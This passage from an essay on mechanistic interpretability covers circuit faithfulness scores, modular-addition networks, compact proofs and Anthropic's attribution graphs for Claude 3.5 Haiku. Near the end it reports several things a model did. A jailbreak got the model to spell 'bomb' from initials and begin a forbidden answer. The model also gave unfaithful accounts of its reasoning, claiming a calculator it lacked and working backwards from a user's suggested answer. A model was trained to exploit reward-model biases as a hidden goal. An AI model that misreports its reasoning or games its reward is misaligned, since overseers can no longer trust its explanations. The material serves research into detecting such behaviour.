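One choice is whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections, but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the score rose, and the version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median well over 100 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit's output favours the right name more strongly than the full model's does. The score fell when they replaced each activation with its value from a single sentence with other names, rather than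 an average over many sentences. It also fell when they ablated components at every position in the sentence, rather than only at the positions the circuit leaves out.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters, as two invented prompts show.

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 150% |
| Average over both | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% |

If you average the logit differences first, the circuit recovers 90 per cent. If you average the two percentages instead, it recovers 112.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, while Miller and colleagues used the second and got substantially higher figures. Neither average shows that the circuit recovered too much on one prompt and too little on the other. In the real data, the middle half of the prompts spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens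 of thousands of per cent because the percentage becomes very large when the full model's own logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average, but not on many individual prompts.

Faithfulness scores vary partly because the methods test different things, so the variation doesn't make the scores arbitrary. If you replace activations with zeros, you also destroy the information that a name should come next, so a faithful circuit has to include the components that compute it. If you replace them with averages, the circuit is given this information and only has to choose between names.

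Miller and colleagues showed the effect in tiny transformers compiled from a written program, so the right answer was known. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had failed to recover the full true circuit, which earlier researchers had defined to include a connection that carried only the positions of the tokens. Those positions are the same for every input, so swapping in another input's value makes no difference, although zeroing the connection does. Once the definition of the true circuit matched the ablation that the methods used, all three recovered it perfectly.

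### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary ablation can show that the rest of the model is unnecessary without showing that the labels on the remaining parts are right. In 2022, Redwood Research, a nonprofit where most of Wang's team worked, proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing.

The researcher first writes down what information each part of the circuit is supposed to pass on. Suppose the claim is that the Duplicate Token Heads pass on only the position of the first "John". Then replacing their output with their output from another sentence should make no difference as long as the repeated name is in the same position, even if the names, the shop and the drink are all different. Causal scrubbing makes such replacements everywhere at once, drawing each one at random from the inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the behaviour survives, the explanation covers everything that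 matters on those inputs, but if the model gets worse, some part was using information that the explanation left out.

Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, replacing their output with output from other sentences. When those sentences had different names in the same positions, the replacement had little effect, less than 8 per cent of the drop caused by interfering with the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. When the new output gave the wrong position, it caused at least 88 per cent of that drop. This supports the claim about position much better than an overall score of 87 per cent could.

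The full procedure treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues describe the procedure as often intractable in practice. Because it tests randomly drawn inputs, it also can't rule out an input on which the explanation fails badly.

### A network that adds on a circle

The trained network that comes closest to being fully explained is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Adding modulo 113 means subtracting 113 whenever the total is 113 or more. Clocks do the same with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

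The network turned out to place each number at an angle on a circle, and to add angles using school trigonometry. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which gives (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. It then combines them:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

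sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, where 1 o'clock is. To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate c, at angle C:

score = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(A + B − C)

The right answer, 1, scores 1. The candidate 2 scores 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score almost as high as the right answer. The network therefore uses five circles at once and steps through the numbers at a different speed, or frequency, on each. On the circle where each step covers 14/113 of a turn, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. It also scores high on two of the other circles, but its scores on the remaining two are negative. If all five circles count equally, the right answer gets 5 in total and the answer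 that is wrong by 8 gets about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The formula, with a fitted weight for each of the five frequencies, accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow simple combinations of sines and cosines at a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those neurons with the fitted formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy didn't change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, but keeping only those five cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the part of the output that the explanation omits was slightly harming performance.

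The explanation also covered training. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the possible sums. It memorised these early but failed on the rest until, after roughly 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly started to get them right, a change researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the circular mechanism had been growing gradually for thousands of passes before the test results improved. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, a rule that pushes weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers, but Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when this would happen.

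This network nearly meets the Deep Blue standard, if researchers may choose directions and frequencies as their units. So a grown network can be understood in detail. But this one performed a single task with only 12,769 possible inputs, and the explanation turned out to be mathematics that people already knew.

### A different algorithm for the same sums

Similar networks trained on the same sums don't always find the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, and made one network's attention always weight both numbers equally. That network also put the numbers on circles, but it couldn't easily multiply the sines and cosines. Instead, it averaged the two points, which gives a point inside the circle.

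In the clock example, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees. The point halfway between 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies at 195 degrees, on the same line through the centre. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on to find the sum. Unlike the clock method, this method fails on a single circle when the two numbers are directly opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The network makes up for this by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

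Zhong and colleagues also tried to fit the wrong explanation to this network. When they restricted the network to one of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in its output scores, and the clock formula for 75 per cent. Anyone who knew only the clock method might have concluded from the 75 per cent that it was a decent but incomplete explanation, when it was the wrong algorithm. This is a serious problem for every partial score in interpretability, since nobody has the right explanation of a language model to compare with the candidate.

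Many of their networks used neither method. Of the networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The rest formed lines or stranger curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. The researchers had deliberately varied the attention and sometimes the width, so we can't infer from these figures what ordinary training would produce. Still, the results show that an explanation of one network can't be assumed to hold for another, even when both always give the right answer.

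*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a more general method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets you identify a number from several remainders. For example, if a positive number below 35 leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7, it must be 17. Each group of neurons in these networks likewise narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together single one out. If that is right, the two networks use the same general method but differ in the details. You can predict that both will add correctly from the general method alone, but you need the details to predict that the pizza network is weakest on opposite numbers.

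### Arithmetic without a tidy algorithm

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, and the result looks much messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four open models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B. Their circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, but it included most of the MLPs, so we can learn little from the score alone about how the model does the calculation.

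They then looked at single neurons in the middle and later layers, and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough. Many of these neurons follow simple rules about the numbers. One is active on subtraction prompts whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, that includes the right answer, 158, and about thirty wrong ones. Others respond when one of the numbers in the prompt falls within a certain range, or when both follow some pattern. Each rule raises some scores slightly, and the right answer usually gets the most increases.

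Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of rule. Their standard was fairly lenient, because a neuron counted if the prompts that most activated it overlapped with a rule's prompts by more than 0.6. They also used only prompts the model had answered correctly, so the 0.96 does not cover its mistakes.

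The contrast with the clock matters for MIRI's argument. If language models usually solved problems with compact algorithms, researchers could hope to write each one down in a few lines. They can't summarise a bag of thousands of small rules that way. They can explain any one rule, but they still have to run them all to get the answer, so the explanation is close to the bare arithmetic. Still, people can recognise the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, so their results show that the mechanism is long and untidy, but not that it is alien.

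### Turning an explanation into a proof

All these tests measure how well an explanation does on average. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead sought provable guarantees of model performance. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

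The networks do this by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Each increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so when attention is split between 50 and 51, about 77 per cent goes to 51. The researchers used this explanation to write programs that compute a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and to prove that the bound holds.

You can prove the network's accuracy without understanding how it works, by running it on all 16.8 million possible lists. If you can explain which lists the network treats alike, you can skip most of them. But wherever the explanation is incomplete, you have to assume the worst case in the proof. Gross and colleagues describe this as an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to the most harmful values they could take.

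| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only how much anyone can prove about them changes. A gap in an explanation therefore leads to a weaker guarantee or a longer proof. Across 102 kinds of proof, the researchers found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding gave better bounds. The bound also depends on the proof technique. Without one mathematical refinement, the guarantee in the last row falls from 70 to 35 per cent.

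Most of the trouble comes from what looks like noise. In the part of the network that decides where to attend, one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The rest hardly affects the network's behaviour, but a proof can't assume that small errors will cancel out. For example, 32 errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 0.6, but in the worst case they add up to 3.2. When such errors pass through several components, the worst case grows until the proof guarantees nothing useful. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle, which they met in a network with one layer.

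*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can be used to grade mechanistic explanations from any source. But these proofs need a precise statement of what the model should do, and "does not deceive its users" is harder to formalise than "outputs the largest number".

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off in terms of length. They measure an explanation by the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to correct its errors. They argue that current methods only approximate faithfulness, and propose rearranging a network into simpler parts without changing what it computes. The parts would then be exact by construction, and researchers could concentrate on making them simple.

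### Decomposing the weights

Splitting up the weights themselves is a practical step in that direction. In early 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which searches for weight components that add up to the network's original weights. It tries to make each component as simple as possible and to use as few as possible on any one input. A component might, for example, hold the part of every layer's weights that deals with a single fact.

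Components that sum to a network's true weights are appealing because they should account for the whole network, whereas an SAE describes activations and misses some of them. But a decomposition could be exact and still contain components that nobody can describe. The share of the network explained would then depend on how many components had a tested label. The first experiments used toy networks in which the researchers already knew what they should find.

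### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can also change the network instead of the method for analyzing it. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training as one way to make a model interpretable by design. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models on computer code while forcing the great majority of the weights to be exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a researcher can follow all of them.

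One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this was small enough to draw on a page. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the quotation. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

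With the size of the model held fixed, setting more weights to zero made it worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers estimated that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary one of similar ability. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, while GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights.

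The experiment shows that a network can be both grown and legible, since people can read the quotation-mark circuit even though gradient descent produced it. But no company could afford to spend a hundred times as much on its largest models. It may be easier to train small sparse models that imitate parts of an ordinary one, and the OpenAI team reported preliminary results on this.

### Language models as circuit explainers

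The studies of GPT-2 small and the adding networks took so much manual work that nobody could repeat it for every behaviour of a large model. Finding a circuit's components is already largely automatic, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares methods for doing this on the same models and tasks. It scores circuits of many sizes separately on how well they perform and how closely they match the full model, so outperforming the full model no longer makes a circuit count as faithful.

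People still have to explain what the components do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this instead. They gave agents 84 small circuits whose functions were known because researchers had trained the networks to follow written programs. An agent examined each component, proposed a function for it, wrote code to test the proposal and tried again if the test failed.

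Famous circuits make poor test questions because an agent that remembers the literature can score well without looking at any activations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's answer to a question about the circuit for indirect objects. The answer names the classes of heads and cites the published work, but credits it to Anthropic, although Wang's team came from Redwood Research and Berkeley. Khan and colleagues left this circuit out of their evaluation because agents could answer from memory.

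The best agent chose the right role for 79 per cent of components, and the agent best at describing whole tasks described 83 per cent of them correctly. These figures slightly overstate the agents' ability. There were only five roles to choose from, and always guessing the most common one would have scored 44 per cent. When the agents had to describe a component in their own words, the best average mark was 0.59 out of 1. The circuits were also tiny, with about two components each.

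Khan and colleagues then tested agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a naturally trained model. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly, and one based on GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses from what they observed. They failed more often when testing those hypotheses, because the tests didn't settle the question or the code didn't run. Confident but poorly tested explanations have also been the most common mistake among human researchers in this field, and an agent can produce far more of them in a day.

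## Attribution graphs: tracing single answers in a commercial model

The circuits for indirect objects and modular addition each cover a whole task, but they came from models that are tiny compared with a commercial chatbot. Researchers can study a much larger model if they settle for explaining one answer to one prompt. Anthropic published two papers on this approach in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features, and the influences between them, that led to one output on one prompt.

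### Replacing the MLPs with features

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the imitated MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The imitation of the fifth layer's MLP is therefore a sum over the features of the first five layers:

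imitated output of MLP 5 = D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + D₃a₃ + D₄a₄ + D₅a₅

Each a lists the strengths of one layer's features, and each D contains the directions that those features write to layer 5. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as it does for an SAE, but sums the squared error over all layers.

Features that write to many layers make the graphs shorter, because models often keep a piece of information strong by adding it to the stream repeatedly. Ameisen and colleagues gave a small research model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may misdescribe the model. It also leaves out a loop, visible in the longer graph, in which features for Copenhagen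 and Denmark strengthen each other.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a chip used to train AI models, and that one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,800 hours.

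Next, the researchers replace all the MLPs with their imitations and leave the attention layers unchanged. They call the result a replacement model. This is a harder test than splicing a dictionary into one layer, because each layer's features are now computed from a stream that already contains errors from earlier layers. The replacement model often gives a different answer from the original.

### Making the copy exact on one prompt

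To explain a particular answer, the researchers correct the replacement model for that prompt. They run the original model, record where each attention head attended and how much each rescaling step shrank the stream, and hold these quantities fixed. They also add back the difference between each true MLP output and its imitation as an error node. The corrected copy has exactly the same activations and output as the original on this prompt.

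The error nodes guarantee this exact match, so it is no evidence that the features are good. A transcoder with no features would match just as well, because the error nodes would supply everything. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to an approximation of a curve at one point, which can become inaccurate as soon as you move away from that point.

With attention and rescaling fixed, working out the influence of one feature on another takes one multiplication:

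influence of A on B = strength of A × weight from A to B

The weight covers all routes from A to B through the residual stream and the attention heads. The influences on B from features, input tokens and error nodes add up to B's strength before its threshold applies. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of influences. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and connections that contribute most to the output, directly or through other nodes. People then label the remaining features and group those that play the same role. For example, three features were active on the word "Digital" in a prompt about an acronym. They respond to different uses of the word, but they played the same role here because only its first letter mattered.

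Finally, the researchers test the graph by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the answer change as expected from the graph. If feature A directly influences feature B in the graph, suppressing A while attention stays fixed will weaken B almost by construction, so the test is informative mainly in showing whether the effect continues from B to later features and the output.

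### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

The researchers gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it answered 95. There are only 10,000 such sums of two numbers below 100, so they could plot how strongly each feature responded to every one. By contrast, nobody can test a feature about law on every relevant input. The graph shows several routes to the answer, and these two are the easiest to follow.

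| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Number to add | Something near 57 | Something ending in 9 |
| Look up the pair | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two routes together give an answer that neither could give alone. They resemble the overlapping rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues found in open models, but the graph also shows how the rules feed into each other.

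The model needs the intermediate step in the middle row of the table, where features recognise particular pairs of inputs, because a feature cannot pick out a particular sum in one step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. To detect in one step that two numbers add up to 5, it would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs in different pairs, so their two totals combined equal those of 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 combined. At least one of them must therefore pass the threshold too, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

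Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route collapsed, but the features for "near 92" stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the answer's rough size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers caution against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the rough-size route without affecting the last digit, as the graph predicted.

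Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in one word, and then asked how it had got the answer. Haiku wrote that it had used the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. The better evidence against carrying is that the rough-size route survived without the last digits, since in the school method the tens depend on what the ones carry over. An answer of 98 wouldn't rule out carrying, because 9 plus 9 also carries a 1.

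Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, and it learned to do sums in whatever way gradient descent found.

Haiku gave this explanation after it had answered. When a model writes out its steps before answering, those steps can be part of the mechanism, because the model takes its own text as input. Lindsey and colleagues traced three cases of this kind. In one, Haiku wrote out a square root, and the graph showed that it had computed it. In another, it wrote that it had used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423. It had no calculator, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation, though the researchers say they can't rule out one that the graph missed.

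In the remaining case, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. This supports MIRI's warning that written reasoning may not match the real mechanism, but interpretability research caught the mismatch.

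### Cities, rhymes and citations

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time.

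When asked for a rhyming couplet, Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted planned words into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacked the features.

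The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts with no written sums, such as a list of citations that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the feature was active where the model had to predict that year. Replacing it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the prediction to 1998. This is some of the strongest evidence in either paper, because a label based on plain arithmetic correctly predicted what the feature would do in a very different text.

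### How much of an answer the graphs account for

The two papers contain several figures that people could quote as the share explained, but each has a different denominator.

| Figure | Model | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18-layer research model | Test predictions on which the replacement model, without error nodes, ranked the same token first |
| About a quarter | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts the researchers tried for which a graph gave them "satisfying insight" |
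| 61% | 18-layer research model | Influence on one answer that started at the input tokens and not at error nodes |

The 50 per cent figure comes from a deliberately hard test, limited to tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Haiku may do worse than the research model on the same test, because its transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, while the research model's had 11.5 per cent.

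The 61 per cent takes more explaining. Suppose the output "95" gets 60 per cent of its input from features for "ends in 5", 30 per cent from features for "near 92", and 10 per cent from error nodes. Suppose also that error nodes supply 20 per cent of the input to the first group and 30 per cent of the input to the second, and that the rest comes straight from the tokens. The share of the influence that starts at the tokens is then:

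0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.69

The error nodes account for the other 31 per cent, even though only 10 per cent reaches the output from them directly.

The real figure comes from a graph for a sentence about patent examiners, which the model completed with "telephone". Error nodes supplied about a fifth of the direct input to the important nodes, but 39 per cent of all the influence on the answer started in them. When each layer had a separate transcoder, error nodes supplied 22 per cent of the direct input, but 63 per cent of the influence started in them. Paths are generally longer in such graphs, giving errors more places to enter. Both results concern a single sentence, and influence includes effects both for and against the answer, so the remaining 61 per cent in the first graph is not the share of the model's reasons that people know.

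Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. They removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. The sizes of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graphs. This is a good correlation, but it ignores whether a feature went up or down. They also made the same changes in the original model and in its corrected copy. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

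The interventions in the case studies are coarser than this. The researchers usually suppressed whole groups of features, often by setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength because setting them to zero had too little effect. They also tried different ranges of layers and generally used the one with the largest effect. These choices are reasonable for checking that a mechanism exists, but they tend to overstate how much the answer depends on it.

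### Why attention went where it did

Because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model, a graph shows what information moved between positions in the text but not why. For some prompts, this leaves out everything of interest. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Researchers had understood this mechanism, the circuit that completes "Mrs Dalloway", since 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backwards here.

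They had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced Haiku's answer, B, to features active just after the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. They then found three features by hand that respond to correct options, and interventions showed that these were important. They describe much of the remaining explanation as conjecture.

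One jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, got Haiku to spell out the word "bomb" from the initials of other words and begin a forbidden answer. The model broke off at the start of the next sentence. Lindsey and colleagues then set the features for a new sentence to zero. With attention held fixed, the model still refused, but in different words. When they let attention respond to the change, it continued the forbidden answer. The features therefore enabled the refusal mainly through their effect on attention, which the graph couldn't show.

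In principle, researchers can break attention down into features as well. How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on a score, and that score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum of (strength of feature i here) × (strength of feature j there) × (how well i matches j)

An informal Anthropic note from July 2025 applies this to repeated text. The second "Aunt" has a feature for the word itself, and "Sally" has a feature meaning that the previous word was "Aunt". A head that gives this pair of features a high weight will attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". The method is difficult to use because 235 active features at each position produce about 55,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Several heads may also contribute to the same behavior, in which case no single head's score explains it well.

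At the end of that month, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a method for explaining attention patterns through interactions between features, and added the results to attribution graphs. This addresses the largest gap in the original method. But in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (February 2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues still wrote that the field lacked tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token. They look for a small number of interpretable directions along which the attending and attended positions match, which would avoid listing thousands of pairs of features.

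Ordinary attention heads spread some attention over every token. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Florent Draye and colleagues simplified this by fine-tuning a language model so that each head attended only to specific tokens. The model's performance stayed close to the original's, and its attribution graphs had fewer intermediate components and were easier to analyse. If this works for frontier models too, much of the complexity of attention may be unnecessary. But an explanation of the fine-tuned model may not apply to the original.

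### Inactive features

A graph shows only the features that were active, but a model's answer can also depend on features that were inactive. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations. When a question mentions somebody the model has learned about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers. This sometimes goes wrong, as when Haiku recognised a researcher's name and made up the title of a paper. Explaining such a mistake requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph doesn't show them.

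Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. Such comparisons work if you already suspect which difference matters. On any prompt, tens of millions of features in Haiku's transcoder are inactive, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for those that would become active if a single other feature were missing. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the method on PyPI, also computes influences only for features with a strength above zero. Its users can set any feature to any strength and observe the effect, but this doesn't help them find which features to test.

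### Cutting the graph down

With the default settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about 20 per cent. Smaller graphs lose more. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources still in the graph. For the acronym of an invented security group, it was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

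The diagrams in the papers are smaller still, because the researchers group features by hand and leave out those they consider boring, such as features that indicate the prompt is about mathematics, even though the model needs these too. Lindsey and colleagues call "massive complexity" their most consistent finding, and say there is almost always more to a mechanism than they describe. A practised researcher can usually get the overall picture from a successful graph in one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. Though fast for a single explanation, this is slow for a company whose models answer millions of questions.

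Labels lose information as well. When the researchers labelled the addition features from ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as taking the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They corrected these mistakes using plots of all 10,000 sums. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse such errors must be for dozens of slightly different features about refusing a request, for which no such plot exists.

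### From one prompt to many

A graph for 36 + 59 doesn't by itself show how Haiku adds 47 and 12. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each relevant feature covered only some contexts. Larger transcoders made this worse, so although they reduce the error nodes, they also make it harder to recognise the same mechanism in different prompts.

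A similar problem arises when Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. Someone who compared the pruned graphs would therefore underestimate how much of the mechanism the languages share.

The natural way to find general mechanisms is to read the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. This worked quite well for arithmetic, where Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums and could make sense of most of the connections between them. Across all subjects, they mostly found the connections hard to understand. Features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them because they share the same residual stream. In the 18-layer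 model, many of the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Weighting the connections by how often both features are active removes many of these, but it also hides cases where one feature consistently prevents the other from activating.

Later researchers have looked for units that generalise better. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes attention heads with readable rules. Each rule applies to any prompt that contains a particular pattern, and makes a feature in the output more or less likely. Barez and colleagues also describe an approach from Anthropic that replaces an MLP with a set of simple operations, only a few of which apply to any one input. A single rotation could then represent an addition that would otherwise need many features for particular numbers. However,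 the operations are large matrices, which can themselves be hard to interpret.

### How the published cases were chosen

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even in these cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The success rate of about a quarter is a judgement by the people who built the method, about prompts they had chosen, so it doesn't estimate the share of Haiku's behaviour that anyone can explain. For arbitrary prompts, that share could well be lower.

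Selection is less of a problem for the individual findings. One successful swap of Texas for California is enough to show that the model can reason in two steps, however many other prompts failed. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust those choices to fit the results. However, they did not register their predictions in advance. They say that many of the mechanisms surprised them, but they call this a subjective answer.

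The failures are more worrying if they cluster in particular kinds of prompt, and there are signs that they do. In one test, a user asked Haiku in scrambled spelling for a program to steal passwords. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had been trained on ordinary text and represented the unusual prompt poorly. People who want to misuse a model have good reason to write prompts like this.

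In the cases most relevant to safety, the researchers also began with a good idea of the answer. Besides Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the program that scores answers during training. One such bias favoured poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features for these biases cut the probability of that verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. This shows that researchers can link a hidden goal to behaviour when they already know the goal. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss the computation that matters in a safety audit, so finding no problem would be only slightly reassuring.

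Outsiders can't repeat the Haiku experiments without the model's weights, but they can use circuit-tracer to make graphs and run interventions on open models for which someone has trained transcoders. They can choose their own prompts and count the failures, which would give a fairer estimate of how often the method works than a collection of good examples. Anthropic's own summary of its two papers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, doesn't claim a high success rate so far, and states that the company doesn't understand how its models do most of the things they do.

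## Controlled comparisons: whether the explanations beat simple baselines

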